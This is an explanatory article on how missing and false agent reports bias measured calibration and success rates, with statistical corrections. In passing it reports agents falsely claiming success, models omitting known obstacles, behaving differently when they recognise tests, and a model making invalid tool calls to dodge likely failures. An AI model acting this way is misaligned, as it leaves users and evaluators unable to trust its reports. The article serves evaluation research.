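Estimating calibration requires both the agent's stated confidence and the outcome of each run. If a run left no report, an independent check can recover the outcome but not the confidence the agent would have stated. An evaluator who checks all 1,000 runs of the invented agent A still has only 800 stated probabilities to compare with outcomes.

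Missing reports can make an overconfident agent look well calibrated. Whether they do depends on why the reports are missing, especially on whether the chance of a report being missing varies with the agent's confidence or with the outcome of the run.

### ECE, Brier score and AUROC

Researchers mostly use three measures of stated confidence. Let cᵢ be the probability of success that the agent states in run i, and let yᵢ be 1 if the run succeeded and 0 if it failed.

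Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts runs into bins by stated probability, such as 60% to 70%, and compares the mean stated probability in each bin with the success rate there. With n runs in total and n_b runs in bin b,

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) × |mean of c in bin b − mean of y in bin b|

A perfectly calibrated agent has an ECE of 0. ECE depends on where the bins begin and end, so *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (Xi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same ten equal-width bins for every method it compares.

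The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome:

Brier score = (1/n) × Σᵢ (cᵢ − yᵢ)²

A lower Brier score is better, and an agent that always states 50% scores 0.25. Poor calibration raises the score, but so does giving similar probabilities to successes and failures.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures only ranking. Pick one successful run and one failed run at random, and call their stated probabilities c⁺ and c⁻. Then

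AUROC = P(c⁺ > c⁻) + ½ × P(c⁺ = c⁻)

An AUROC of 1 means that every success had a higher stated probability than every failure, and 0.5 is what random guessing would give on average. Halving all of an agent's stated probabilities would leave the AUROC unchanged.

An agent can score well on ECE and badly on AUROC. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained a small model to state its chance of eventual success at every step of text-based household tasks. Before training, the stated chance averaged 47.5%, although only 5.7% of steps belonged to successful attempts. Four versions of the training lowered the average to 8–16% and ECE from 0.419 to 0.053–0.115. Hathidara attributes much of the fall in ECE to the model learning how rarely it succeeds. An agent that always stated its own success rate would have an ECE of 0 but an AUROC of 0.5, which is chance level.

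### When the loss depends on confidence

Suppose that an unsure agent runs out of time more often because it keeps rechecking its work, and that among runs with the same confidence, successes and failures are equally likely to produce a report. The reported runs at each confidence level are then a fair sample of all runs at that level, so the observed success rate for each level is correct. Averages across levels are still wrong because confident runs make up too large a share of the reports.

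For example, a hypothetical agent states 90% confidence in half of its runs and 50% in the other half. It succeeds in 80% of the first group and 20% of the second, so it is overconfident by 10 and 30 points, and its ECE is 0.20. If 95% of the confident runs produce a report but only 40% of the unsure ones do, confident runs make up 70% of the reports. The agent then looks better calibrated, because its ECE falls to 0.16 and its Brier score falls from 0.21 to 0.19. But its AUROC also falls, from 0.80 to 0.77, which makes it look worse, because many of the unreported runs were failures that the agent had correctly rated as doubtful.

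ECE would have risen instead if the agent had been better calibrated in its unsure runs. To correct the averages, the evaluator would need to know how often the agent would have stated each probability across all launches. The evaluator can get this from confidence estimates collected before each run, but not from estimates due at the end.

### When the loss depends on the outcome

The damage is worse when failed runs leave reports less often than successful runs with the same confidence. Take all runs at one confidence level, and let q be their true success rate. Let a1 be the share of successful runs that report and a0 the share of failed runs that report. Out of N runs, a1 × q × N are reported successes and a0 × (1 − q) × N are reported failures, so the observed success rate is

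a1·q / (a1·q + a0·(1 − q))

Suppose that agent A always states a 70% chance of success, and would have done so in its unreported runs too. It reported 560 of its 600 successes and 240 of its 400 failures, so the reporting rates are about 0.93 for successes (a1) and 0.60 for failures (a0). With q = 0.60, the formula gives a success rate among reported runs of 0.56 / (0.56 + 0.24), or 70%. A therefore looks perfectly calibrated in the reports, but it is overconfident by 10 points because it succeeded in only 60% of all its runs.

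| Invented example: A always states 70% | 800 reported runs | All 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 70% | 60% |
| Overconfidence | 0 points | 10 points |
| ECE | 0 | 0.10 |
| Brier score | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The formula is simpler in odds (successes divided by failures). The observed odds are the true odds multiplied by a1/a0, so the bias in the odds depends only on the ratio of the two reporting rates. If a fault halved both of A's rates, coverage would drop from 80% to 40%, but the observed success rate would stay at 70%.

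A's ratio is about 1.56. An agent with the same ratio at every confidence level would show these success rates:

| True success rate at a level | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate among reports | 15% | 40% | 61% | 78% | 93% |

The error is largest, at about 11 points, near the middle of the range and shrinks towards 0% and 100%. An agent perfectly calibrated over all of its runs would therefore look underconfident. A developer who adjusted the agent's stated probabilities to match the reports would make it overconfident.

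Real ratios can be higher. In the browser tests by Yin and colleagues, the text version of Claude Opus 4.7 took a completion action in about 92% of the runs that passed and 52% of those that failed, a ratio of almost 1.8. At that ratio, runs with a true success rate of 50% would appear to succeed 64% of the time. This is only a rough guide to the size of the effect, because the agents in those tests were not asked for a probability.

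AUROC does not change if reporting depends only on the outcome. It compares a random success with a random failure, and the reported successes and failures are still representative of all successes and failures. But the failures most likely to go unreported may be hopeless runs, such as those stuck in a loop. If the agent would have given those runs a low probability of success, the reports leave out the failures that are easiest to recognise, and the measured AUROC is too low.

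A's 10 points of overconfidence also depend on what it would have stated in the 200 unreported runs. Let c̄1 be the mean stated probability in the reported runs and c̄0 the mean that the agent would have stated in the others. The success rates p1 and p0 and the coverage π mean the same as before. Then

overconfidence in reports − overconfidence in all runs = (1 − π) × [(c̄1 − c̄0) − (p1 − p0)]

If A would always have stated 70%, the difference is 0.2 × (0 − 0.50), or −10 points. But if A would have stated 20% in the unreported runs, matching its success rate there, the difference is zero and A is calibrated on average. Missing reports hide overconfidence when the agent's confidence in the unreported runs would have fallen less than its success rate did.

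### A test on single questions

Xi and colleagues tested how much missing confidence scores matter in a simpler setting, where a model answers a factual question once and uses no tools. They took 1,000 questions from each of four question sets and sampled ten answers per question with each of two open models, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-8B. The prompt asked for reasoning, then an answer and a confidence score from 1 to 100 in a fixed format. Another model graded the answers, so answers without a score could still be graded. Coverage here is the share of answers with a valid score.

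| Question set | Qwen: correct | Qwen: coverage | Ministral: correct | Ministral: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 73% | 98.0% | 66% | 95.7% |
| EntityQuestions | 27% | 90.3% | 21% | 95.0% |
| NQ-open | 44% | 72.3% | 37% | 79.8% |
| SimpleQA-Verified | 7% | 84.9% | 6% | 88.7% |

Difficulty alone does not explain the missing scores. Both models left out the most scores on NQ-open, even though they answered far more questions correctly there than on SimpleQA-Verified.

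The study mainly aimed to improve the confidence scores that a model states with its answers. The researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier that estimates from a model's internal activity whether its answer is right. They then replaced the confidence scores in the model's own sample answers with the probe's estimates and trained a new model on the edited answers. The new model had a much lower expected calibration error (ECE). But the models differed in how often they gave a valid score, so part of the improvement could have come from comparing different sets of answers.

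To test this, Xi and colleagues calculated their results under three conventions. The first uses only answers with a valid score. The second also drops questions on which any method in the comparison gave fewer than five valid scores out of ten. For Qwen, that left 989 questions in TriviaQA but only 690 in NQ-open. The third uses every answer and sets missing scores to 0. Xi and colleagues report no AUROC for the third because so many answers would tie at 0.

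| ECE, Qwen3-14B | Scored answers only | Common questions | Missing scores set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, original model | 0.178 | 0.177 | 0.182 |
| EntityQuestions, original model | 0.529 | 0.531 | 0.493 |
| NQ-open, original model | 0.436 | 0.423 | 0.410 |
| SimpleQA-Verified, original model | 0.661 | 0.665 | 0.545 |
| NQ-open, retrained model | 0.137 | 0.124 | 0.162 |

The retrained model had a lower ECE than the original on every question set under all three conventions, so missing scores don't explain its advantage, but they do affect its size. On NQ-open, the advantage is about 0.30 under the first two conventions and 0.25 under the third. A shift of 0.05 could reverse the ranking of two models with similar results.

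Setting missing scores to 0 lowered the original model's ECE on NQ-open from 0.436 to 0.410, because a score of 0 is perfectly calibrated for a wrong answer. If every unscored answer had been wrong, the ECE would have fallen to roughly 0.315 (0.723 × 0.436). The smaller drop suggests that around a third of the unscored answers were right. On SimpleQA-Verified, the same calculation gives 0.561, close to the published 0.545, so nearly all of the unscored answers were probably wrong. TriviaQA's ECE rose slightly, because 0 is the worst possible score for a right answer.

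Xi and colleagues therefore warn that this convention does not give an upper bound on ECE. Counting every unreported run as a failure gives the lowest possible success rate, but no single substitute confidence score guarantees the highest possible ECE. A score of 0 creates the largest error for a right answer and the smallest for a wrong one, while a score of 100 does the reverse. Zero is also a poor guess at what the model would have reported. On TriviaQA, stated confidence averaged 67.5% even in the tenth of questions where it was lowest.

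The researchers treat the second convention as their main test, but it addresses only part of the problem. It compares models on the same questions, but it still uses only scored answers, and up to half of the scores for a question can be missing. The bias remains if a model gives a valid score more often with its right answers than with its wrong answers to the same question. The convention also drops the questions on which scores go missing most often. Xi and colleagues say their test does not address why scores went missing.

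The training data, for which each model answered 15,000 questions 20 times, provides some evidence about the cause. Ministral's format failures were concentrated in long answers that the probe rated as unlikely to be right. Answers with a probe estimate below 20% had a median length of 2,064 tokens, compared with 399 for those above 80%. However, the probe's estimates are not the model's stated confidence, and the training answers were generated with more randomness than the test answers.

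In its long answers, Ministral also tended to write several conflicting confidence numbers. The researchers rejected such answers, and only about 19% of answers with a probe estimate below 20% passed their checks. As a result, the mean probe estimate was higher in the answers they kept (0.672) than in a random sample (0.636). For Qwen, the mean barely changed, from 0.722 to 0.723. For some models, then, discarding contradictory reports mostly removes low-confidence answers.

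Agents probably show the same pattern, but not to the same degree. Failed agent runs also tend to be longer, and a longer run has more chances to lose its report. But an agent can lose a report to a time limit, a lack of memory or an impatient user, none of which affected these short answers. If about a third of the unscored NQ-open answers were right, Qwen gave a valid score about 1.2 times as often with right answers as with wrong ones. In the browser tests, the corresponding ratio for finishing a run was almost 1.8. The question-answering results therefore probably understate the problem for agents that often stop early, and they provide little evidence about agents that nearly always finish.

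### How agent studies treat absent reports

Some researchers calculate calibration only from valid reports. In *Agentic Self-Awareness*, Chen, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) gave agents command-line and customer-service tasks, some of which they had made impossible. They asked the agents for the probability that the task was feasible, using a separate query that could not affect the agents' work. This differs from the probability of success because an agent can fail a feasible task.

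On the command-line tasks, the researchers compared the original harness with one that an automated search had improved. AUROC was 0.890 for the original harness, based on 71 valid reports, and 0.880 for the improved one, based on 75. For the Brier score and ECE, they used the same 46 tasks for both harnesses. The improved harness had a lower ECE on those tasks (0.143 compared with 0.192), but the difference was within the margin of error. Using the same tasks makes the comparison fairer, but it doesn't show how either harness would have done on tasks without a valid report. The customer-service test didn't have this problem because all three harnesses gave valid probabilities on all 64 tasks.

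Asking agents for their confidence before the run avoids most missing scores. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) gave three models only the text of each command-line task and asked each model for the probability that it would complete the task. They averaged five answers per task and compared that average with the model's success rate over up to 32 attempts, counting attempts that ended in an error as failures. All three models were overconfident, by 13 to 41 points.

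This method has two drawbacks. An estimate made before launch can't reflect what the agent learns during the run, so it doesn't show whether the agent's final reports are reliable. Counting errors as failures also blames the agent for infrastructure faults, so a model that correctly judged its own ability could still look overconfident if the servers were unreliable. In a separate analysis of why agents fail, Suvarna and colleagues dropped attempts left ungraded by infrastructure errors, since those provide little evidence about the agent's mistakes.

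A third option is to fill in a fixed value. Hathidara records a missing or malformed confidence score as 50% and calls this neutral. In a simulated online shop, the untrained agent gave a well-formed score in only 8% of samples, and its AUROC was 0.502. This is close to chance largely because the other 92% of samples were all set to the same value, which makes most comparisons between a success and a failure ties. If successes and failures had well-formed scores equally often, AUROC could not have exceeded about 0.58, however informative those scores were.

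After training with any of six calibration rewards, the agent always gave a valid score, and its AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.88. Some of this improvement came from learning to give a score at all. Hathidara's test on live household tasks is more convincing, because the untrained agent already gave valid scores 97.8% of the time. In that test, four calibration rewards raised AUROC over the first three steps by 0.05 to 0.10, while rewarding only the format raised it by 0.02.

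Replacing missing scores with 50% can also bias expected calibration error (ECE). If an agent succeeds 10% of the time, each missing score counts as 40 points of overconfidence on average, whatever the agent would have reported.

Researchers can also estimate confidence without asking the agent. In *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026) predict success in coding tasks from the model's internal activity during the run. This method could supply a confidence estimate for a run that ended without a closing statement, though the estimate would come from a classifier and not be a self-report. The method also needs a record of the run, so a crash that destroys the transcript would remove this estimate too. Before fitting any method, Mammen and colleagues excluded runs that had no valid grade or that they could not replay through the model.

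These choices can change the result greatly. The next table applies them to agent A, again assuming that it always states 70% and that, unless noted otherwise, an independent check determines outcomes.

| Treatment of A's 200 unreported runs (invented example) | Overconfidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 0 points | 0 |
| Set the missing probability to 0% | −4 points | 0.04 |
| Set the missing probability to 50% | 6 points | 0.06 |
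| Ask before the run and check every outcome | 10 points | 0.10 |
| Ask before the run and count unreported runs as failures | 14 points | 0.14 |

The same 1,000 runs make A look slightly underconfident, perfectly calibrated or badly overconfident, depending on how missing scores are handled. A published ECE is hard to interpret without knowing the coverage and the rule for missing scores.

### Do only the reports that exist need to be calibrated?

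One objection is that an unreported run has no stated confidence to calibrate. On this view, the ECE of the reported runs is correct, and the 10 points of overconfidence come from assuming confidence levels that A never stated.

The objection is right for someone who has a report and must decide whether to trust it. When A reported a 70% chance of success, it completed the task 70% of the time. A company that sends every report below 80% to a human reviewer needs to know how often runs succeed at each reported level, and runs without reports don't affect that decision. The company needs a separate rule for those runs. Only 20% of A's unreported runs succeeded, so a missing report from A should prompt a check or a new attempt.

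Even this use requires reports to go missing in the same way as they did when the evaluator measured calibration. In the earlier example of a repaired harness, A's reported success rate fell from 70% to 62% even though the agent hadn't changed. If A still stated 70% every time, its reports would now be overconfident by 8 points. A longer time limit or a different group of users could have a similar effect.

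The objection fails when someone uses the stated probabilities to decide whether to launch an agent. A user who expects A to finish seven tasks in ten, because its reports give a 70% chance and seem reliable, will get six. If the agent makes its estimate before the run, every launch has one, and nobody has to imagine what a missing estimate would have been. Calibration should therefore be measured over every launch.

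Leaving out unreported runs can also hide differences in how well agents know their own abilities. If agent B always stated 65%, both agents would look perfectly calibrated in the runs they reported. Over all runs, B would be overconfident by less than 1 percentage point and A by 10, assuming that each would have stated its usual probability in the unreported runs.

Missing reports also matter during training. If developers reward an agent only for the calibration of the reports it makes, it can raise its reward by not reporting when it is unsure, much as Cursor's Composer learned to make invalid tool calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Hathidara's reward removes this incentive. It is 1 − (c − y)², where c is the agent's stated confidence and y is 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, plus a bonus of 0.2 for a well-formed confidence score. A missing score counts as c = 0.5, so an agent that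 omits it gets 0.75 whether it succeeds or fails. An agent that states its true chance of success gets at least 0.95 on average.

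## Are missing reports a bigger problem than false ones?

When an evaluator counts agents' claims of success without checking them, false reports usually cause more error than missing ones. If an independent check determines the outcome of every reported run, false claims no longer matter and missing reports cause all the remaining error. The estimate in this section is the claimed success rate, the share of reports that claim success.

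### Splitting the error in two

Let m be the claimed success rate. As before, p1 is the actual success rate of the reported runs and p is the rate over every launched run. Then

m − p = (m − p1) + (p1 − p)

The term m − p1 is the error from false reports, and p1 − p is the error from missing reports. If the agent gives probabilities instead of claims, m becomes its mean stated probability and m − p1 becomes its overconfidence in the reported runs.

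Suppose that 90% of the reports from each of the two invented agents claim success.

| Invented example | Claimed success | Actual, reported runs | Actual, all runs | Error from false reports | Error from missing reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 90% | 70% | 60.0% | 20 points | 10 points |
| Agent B | 90% | 65% | 64.2% | 25 points | 0.8 points |

The agents look equally good from their claims. A's reports are closer to the truth, but B finishes more of the tasks it starts.

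The 20 points for A are a net figure. A's 800 reports contain 720 claims of success, 160 more than the 560 actual successes. That could mean 160 false claims of success, or 200 false claims and 40 successes that A reported as failures. To tell these apart, an evaluator has to match each report with its outcome.

Counting hidden failures also gives a different split. Suppose A never reports a success as a failure. Then it reports 160 of its 400 failed runs as successes and 80 as failures, and leaves 160 unreported, so false and missing reports hide the same number of failures. False reports still move the success rate more, because a false report counts a failure as a success, while a missing report only removes the failure from the total.

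### How large is the error from false reports?

The best measurements for coding agents come from Kaddour and colleagues. They used 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software changes that average 107 lines across four files. A separate instance of the model gave estimates before, during and after the run. Before the run, it could read the task and the code. During the run, it also saw the agent's work so far, and afterwards it saw the finished code change.

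| Mean estimate of success | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the run | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| After 25% of the steps | 67% | 87% | 58% |
| After 50% of the steps | 63% | 80% | 37% |
| After 75% of the steps | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| After the run | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| After the run, told to look for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| **Actual success** | **35%** | **22%** | **27%** |

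The estimates made after the run were 34 to 55 points too high. If every report were truthful and every unreported run had failed, 52% of GPT-5.2-Codex's runs would have to go unreported for its 35% success rate to look like 73%. The figure would be 56% for Claude and 71% for Gemini. Some of the screenshot agents in the browser tests left more than half of their runs unfinished, but most agents leave far fewer unfinished.

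Confidence fell during the run and rose once the reviewing instance saw the finished change. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking change anchors the reviewer. In one task, on the web browser qutebrowser, the estimate was 45% before the run, when the reviewer noted that the exact name of a setting might be hard to find. The estimate rose to 82% after the reviewer saw the code, which was wrong.

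A drop in confidence during a run was not much use as a sign of failure either, because confidence fell by about as much in runs that succeeded as in runs that failed. If a run breaks off, an analyst who replaces the missing final estimate with the last one made during the run would be mixing two very different scales, since Claude's estimates averaged 17% three-quarters of the way through and 61% at the end.

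Telling the reviewer to look for bugs reduced overconfidence in all three models. But for GPT-5.2-Codex, it lowered the estimates for good and bad code by nearly the same amount, so it did not help distinguish them. The differences for the other two models were more promising but not statistically significant.

These estimates are not quite self-reports. The reviewing instance could not run the code, and an agent that has just seen a test fail may judge its work more accurately. The reviewer might also have favoured its own model's work, but a small comparison found no consistent pattern of this. Both models rated GPT-5.2-Codex's changes higher than Gemini's, GPT-5.2-Codex by 23 points and Gemini by 19.

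Web agents make false claims too, especially when a site behaves in an unfamiliar way. *StressWeb* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) built ten websites with 149 tasks and tested eight models on a normal version and six altered versions of each site. Each run ended when the agent declared it done or failed, or reached the 100-step limit. The researchers then checked the final state of the page.

Agents claimed more successes than they achieved even on the normal sites. The gap was widest when some buttons needed a double click. There, agents claimed 5.3 times as many successes as they achieved, so at least 81% of their claims were false. The share could be higher, because some actual successes may have come in runs that reached the limit without a claim.

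The same change probably also caused more missing reports. Across the eight models, runs averaged 62 steps on the normal sites and 91 on sites with an unannounced double-click rule, so many must have reached the step limit or come close. In at least 96% of runs under the double-click rules, the agent took the same action at least twice in a row, compared with 58% on the normal sites. One agent repeated the same action 92 times. An unfamiliar interface can therefore leave some agents stuck without a report and lead others to falsely report success.

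A much smaller experiment lets us calculate both errors. An independent developer ran a browser agent 160 times, using two models, Mistral Small and gpt-oss-120b, on four short tasks such as logging in and deleting items until one was left. After each run, the harness compared the page with a success condition hidden from the agent. The agent completed the task in 64 runs and falsely reported success in 91. The other 5 runs reached the step limit without a report, and the agent did not report failure in any of the 160.

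All 155 reports therefore claimed success, but only 41% of those runs had succeeded. Counting the 5 unreported runs as failures gives a true success rate of 40%. False reports account for about 59 of the 60 percentage points of error, and missing reports for about 1.

Those proportions may not apply elsewhere. One person wrote the harness, chose the tasks and checked the results, and ran each model only 20 times on each task. Nearly all runs on two of the tasks failed, while every login succeeded. In a separate test, the developer cleared the browser's cookies midway and reloaded the page. Mistral Small detected that the login page had returned and reported failure in 18 of 20 runs, so agents may report obvious failures but miss subtle ones.

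### Obstacles left out of a report

An agent can also submit a report that omits important information. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the two models released in November 2026 did about as well as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but in two tests they more often failed to mention something that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. The safety overview in OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) describes both models as "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work".

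When an agent submits a report but leaves out a problem, such as a missing file, the omission is item nonresponse. Whether it affects the claimed success rate depends on what else the report contains. If the missing file made the task impossible and the agent wrote that it had finished, the report is false. If the agent found a way around the problem, for instance by using substitute data, its claim of success may be true, but the user doesn't learn about the workaround.

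Omissions do more damage when an evaluator uses reports to count problems, because a blank counts as "no problem". Suppose an agent meets an obstacle in 30% of its runs but leaves it out of a third of those reports. The reported rate is then 20%. If a new version meets just as many obstacles but leaves out half of them, the reported rate falls to 15%, and the new version appears to have fewer problems.

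OpenAI substantially reduced these omissions in its coding agent, Codex, by adding instructions. It is harder to know how often they happen in ordinary use. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, points to the system card's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising when it was being tested. If a model reports more carefully when it recognises a test, the measured omission rate will be lower than the rate in ordinary use.

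### Why correcting one error leaves the other

When an evaluator tries to correct agent A's claimed success rate, the result depends on which error they correct and on what the agent would have claimed about its 200 unreported runs.

| Correction (invented example, true rate 60%) | Estimated success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 90% |
| Obtain the missing reports, which claim success as often as the others | 90% |
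| Obtain the missing reports, which turn out to be truthful | 76% |
| Make the existing reports truthful, or check their outcomes | 70% |
| Obtain the missing reports and make every report truthful | 60% |

Collecting more reports may not help if the agent exaggerates as much in the recovered runs as in the others. Statistical adjustment has the same weakness. An analyst could give extra weight to A's reports on long tasks, because long runs are more likely to go missing, but any false claims of success in those reports would then count for more.

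The table also shows that the split is partly a matter of convention. If the missing reports would have been truthful, obtaining them removes 14 points of error and leaves 16 from false claims. If 90% of them would have claimed success, false claims would account for all 30 points. The original split of 20 and 10 points applies to an evaluator who checks the existing reports first, which is usually the practical order because those reports are already available.

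Honesty training has the opposite limitation, because it can't recover missing reports. OpenAI has tested "confessions", in which a model answers and then gives a separate account of any instructions it failed to follow. Training rewards that account only for honesty. A method like this could make A's existing reports truthful and lower the estimate from 90% to 70%. The estimate would still be 10 points too high, because runs that crashed before the agent answered would have no report.

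Agents that get stuck are an exception. In the tests by Bai and colleagues, an agent could end a run at any time by declaring failure. If a stuck agent learned to do this instead of repeating a useless click until step 100, a truthful report would replace a missing one. Training agents to admit failure can therefore reduce both missing and false reports when the agent chooses whether to continue, but not when running out of memory or a provider outage ends the run.

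### Where does each error dominate?

False reports can inflate the measured success rate by at most 1 − p1, because an agent cannot claim success in more than 100% of its reports. Missing reports can inflate it by at most (1 − π) × p1, which happens when every unreported run failed. If the reported runs succeed 20% of the time, false reports can add up to 80 points, but missing reports can add at most 20, however many runs are lost. If the reported runs succeed 95% of the time, false reports can add only 5 points, while losing a fifth of all runs can add up to 19.

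False reports are therefore the greater danger on hard tasks, especially with agents that nearly always finish and nearly always claim success. A company that counts "task complete" messages without checking the work faces this danger. Even when many runs are missing, false claims can inflate the success rate more than the missing reports do. The text version of Claude Opus 4.7 left about a third of its browser runs unfinished, and excluding those runs would add 13 points to its success rate. If each completion action counted as a claim of success, false claims would add another 55 points.

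Missing reports are the bigger problem in benchmarks that test the work but drop the runs that broke off, and when agents report honestly but often break off. If A's losses stayed the same, missing reports would become the larger error once its claimed success rate fell below 80%. As developers make agents more honest, missing reports will account for a larger share of the remaining error.

Missing reports are also easier to detect than false ones. An evaluator who knows that A made 1,000 runs and left 800 reports can see that 200 are missing, but can't tell the 160 false claims from the 560 true ones without checking the work. The evaluator could estimate the error from false reports by checking a random sample of the 800 reported runs, but this would not show how many of the 200 unreported runs succeeded.

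## When can the recorded data correct the estimate?

An evaluator can use recorded data to correct a success rate if two conditions hold. Among runs that look alike in the records, those without a report must succeed as often as those with one. Each group of similar runs must also include some with a report.

Suppose the evaluator knows the outcome only for the runs that reported, but the harness recorded other facts about every launch. These might be the task, its expected length, the tokens used, the number of tool errors, the reason the run ended, and a confidence that the agent stated before it started. As before, X stands for these facts, R is 1 if the run reported, and Y is 1 if it succeeded. The first condition is then MAR given X, which the reports cannot disprove. Statisticians call the second condition positivity:

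P(R = 1 | X) > 0 for every X that occurs

A breach of positivity is easy to see in the records, because it leaves a group of runs without any reports.

### Weighting the reports

Inverse probability weighting uses each reported run to represent similar runs with no report. Horvitz and Thompson proposed it in 1952 for surveys, where the designers set, and so know, each person's chance of selection. As Kang and Schafer (2008) explain in *Demystifying Double Robustness*, when nonresponse is uncontrolled, an analyst has to estimate the chance of a response from the data.

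For the invented agent A, suppose the harness recorded whether each task was short or long.

| Invented example: agent A | Runs | Reported | Successes among reported | Weight | Weighted successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short tasks | 600 | 540 | 432 | 600/540 = 1.11 | 480 |
| Long tasks | 400 | 260 | 128 | 400/260 = 1.54 | 197 |

The evaluator finds the share of runs with a report in each group, which is 90% for short tasks and 65% for long ones. The evaluator then weights each report by one divided by that share, so a report on a short task counts as 1.11 runs and a report on a long task as 1.54. The weighted successes add up to 677 out of 1,000, or 67.7%. This is closer to the true 60% than the unweighted 70%, but still 7.7 points too high.

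Weighting corrected the mix of tasks. Long tasks, on which A does worse, made up 40% of launches but only 32.5% of reports. Weighting could not correct for differences between reported and unreported runs of the same length. On short tasks, 80% of reported runs succeeded, compared with 30% of unreported runs (18 of 60). On long tasks, the figures were 49% and 16% (22 of 140). Within each length, whether a run was reported still depended on whether it succeeded, so the first condition failed.

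The algebra shows where that condition enters. Let π(X) be the share of runs with facts X that report. Then

E[R·Y / π(X)] = E[π(X) · P(Y = 1 | X) / π(X)] = P(Y = 1)

The first step calculates the chance that a run both reports and succeeds by multiplying the two separate chances. This is valid only if reporting and success are independent among runs with the same X.

The same method can work if the harness records a more useful fact about each run. Suppose it had also counted repeated commands, and 250 of A's runs had looped. Of those, 100 reported and none succeeded. Of the other 750 runs, 700 reported and 560 of those succeeded. Weighting then gives 560 × 750/700 = 600 successes, which is exactly right if the unreported runs in each group succeeded at the same rate as the reported ones. The correction for the 150 looping runs that didn't report depends entirely on the 100 that did.

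### Filling in the missing outcomes

Multiple imputation fills in the missing outcomes instead of weighting the known ones. Rubin (1987) set out the method in a book on survey nonresponse. For agent A, the analyst uses the reports to estimate success rates of 80% on short tasks and 49% on long ones. The analyst then randomly assigns a success or failure to each unreported run, using the estimated rate for its task length as the probability of success. The analyst repeats this several times, varying the two rates slightly each time because the reports determine them only approximately.

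Each completed file gives its own success rate, Q. The final estimate is the average over all m files, and Rubin's rule for its variance is

T = Ū + (1 + 1/m) × B

Ū is the average of the ordinary sampling variances, and B is the variance of Q between the files. The extra B/m term accounts for the limited number of files. *Why and when multiple imputation works*, a section of van Buuren's textbook, says analysts traditionally used 3 to 10 files, but the current advice is to use more, for example 50.

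Suppose five completed files for agent A contain 668, 672, 677, 681 and 687 successes. Their average is 677, or 67.7%, the same estimate that weighting gave. Ū is about 0.000219 and B is 0.0000555, so T is about 0.000285. The standard error is the square root of T, about 1.7 percentage points. An analyst who treated one completed file as real data would get a standard error of 1.5 points.

The resulting 95% interval, about 64% to 71%, excludes the true rate of 60%. Rubin's rule accounts for uncertainty about which unreported runs succeeded, but it assumes that they succeeded at the same rate as similar reported runs.

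The choice between weighting and imputation depends on what is missing. Seaman, White and colleagues (2012) explain in *Combining Multiple Imputation and Inverse-Probability Weighting* that weighting requires only a model of who has complete data. Imputation is generally more precise, but it requires a model of everything that is missing. They also describe a combination that imputes isolated gaps and uses weights for larger missing blocks. For agents, that would mean imputing a single lost field in a report and using weights for runs with no report.

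### Combining the two models

A doubly robust estimate uses a model of success and a model of reporting together. Robins, Rotnitzky and Zhao (1994) introduced the underlying class of estimators in *Estimation of Regression Coefficients When Some Regressors are not Always Observed*. With m̂(X) for the predicted chance of success and π̂(X) for the estimated chance of reporting, the estimate over n launched runs is

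(1/n) × Σᵢ [ m̂(Xᵢ) + (Rᵢ / π̂(Xᵢ)) × (Yᵢ − m̂(Xᵢ)) ]

The first term predicts the outcome of every run. The second uses the weighted reports to correct the predictions if they are too high or too low on average.

Suppose an analyst ignores task length and predicts a 70% chance of success for each of A's runs. Short tasks then have 54 more reported successes than predicted, and long tasks have 54 fewer. With the correct weights, the correction is (1.11 × 54 − 1.54 × 54) / 1,000, or −2.3 points, which brings the estimate back to 67.7%.

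| Model of reporting (invented example) | Model of success | Estimate for agent A |
|---|---|---|
| By task length | By task length | 67.7% |
| By task length | 70% for every run | 67.7% |
| 80% for every run | By task length | 67.7% |
| 80% for every run | 70% for every run | 70.0% |

Bang and Robins (2005), in *Doubly Robust Estimation in Missing Data and Causal Inference Models*, say doubly robust estimation gives the analyst two chances to get the answer nearly right. Both depend on MAR, so neither can bring agent A's estimate down to 60%. They also suggest comparing the weighted, predicted and doubly robust estimates to check the models, but warn that the three can agree on a wrong value. With task length in both models, all three estimates for agent A are 67.7%.

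How much harm two wrong models do is a matter of dispute. Under MAR, the error of the doubly robust estimate in large samples is the average of

(m̂(X) − m(X)) × (1 − π(X) / π̂(X))

where m and π are the true values. The product is zero if either model is right, and usually small if both are nearly right. But if 10% of some kind of run reports and the model estimates 1%, the second factor is −9, and a small error in the predicted success rate becomes a large one.

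In a simulation by Bang and Robins with a true mean of 1, the doubly robust estimate had a bias of −0.32 when both of its models were wrong. Weighting alone had a bias of −0.31 and prediction alone −0.36, so combining the wrong models did no particular harm. Kang and Schafer found a much worse case, in which the true mean was 210, the respondents' mean was 200, and both models were plausible but somewhat wrong. In samples of 1,000, the root mean square error was 157 for the standard doubly robust estimate and 1.72 for simple prediction. The doubly robust estimate's median error was only 5.3, because a few enormous weights caused most of the root mean square error. Evaluators should therefore check the largest weights before they trust a doubly robust estimate.

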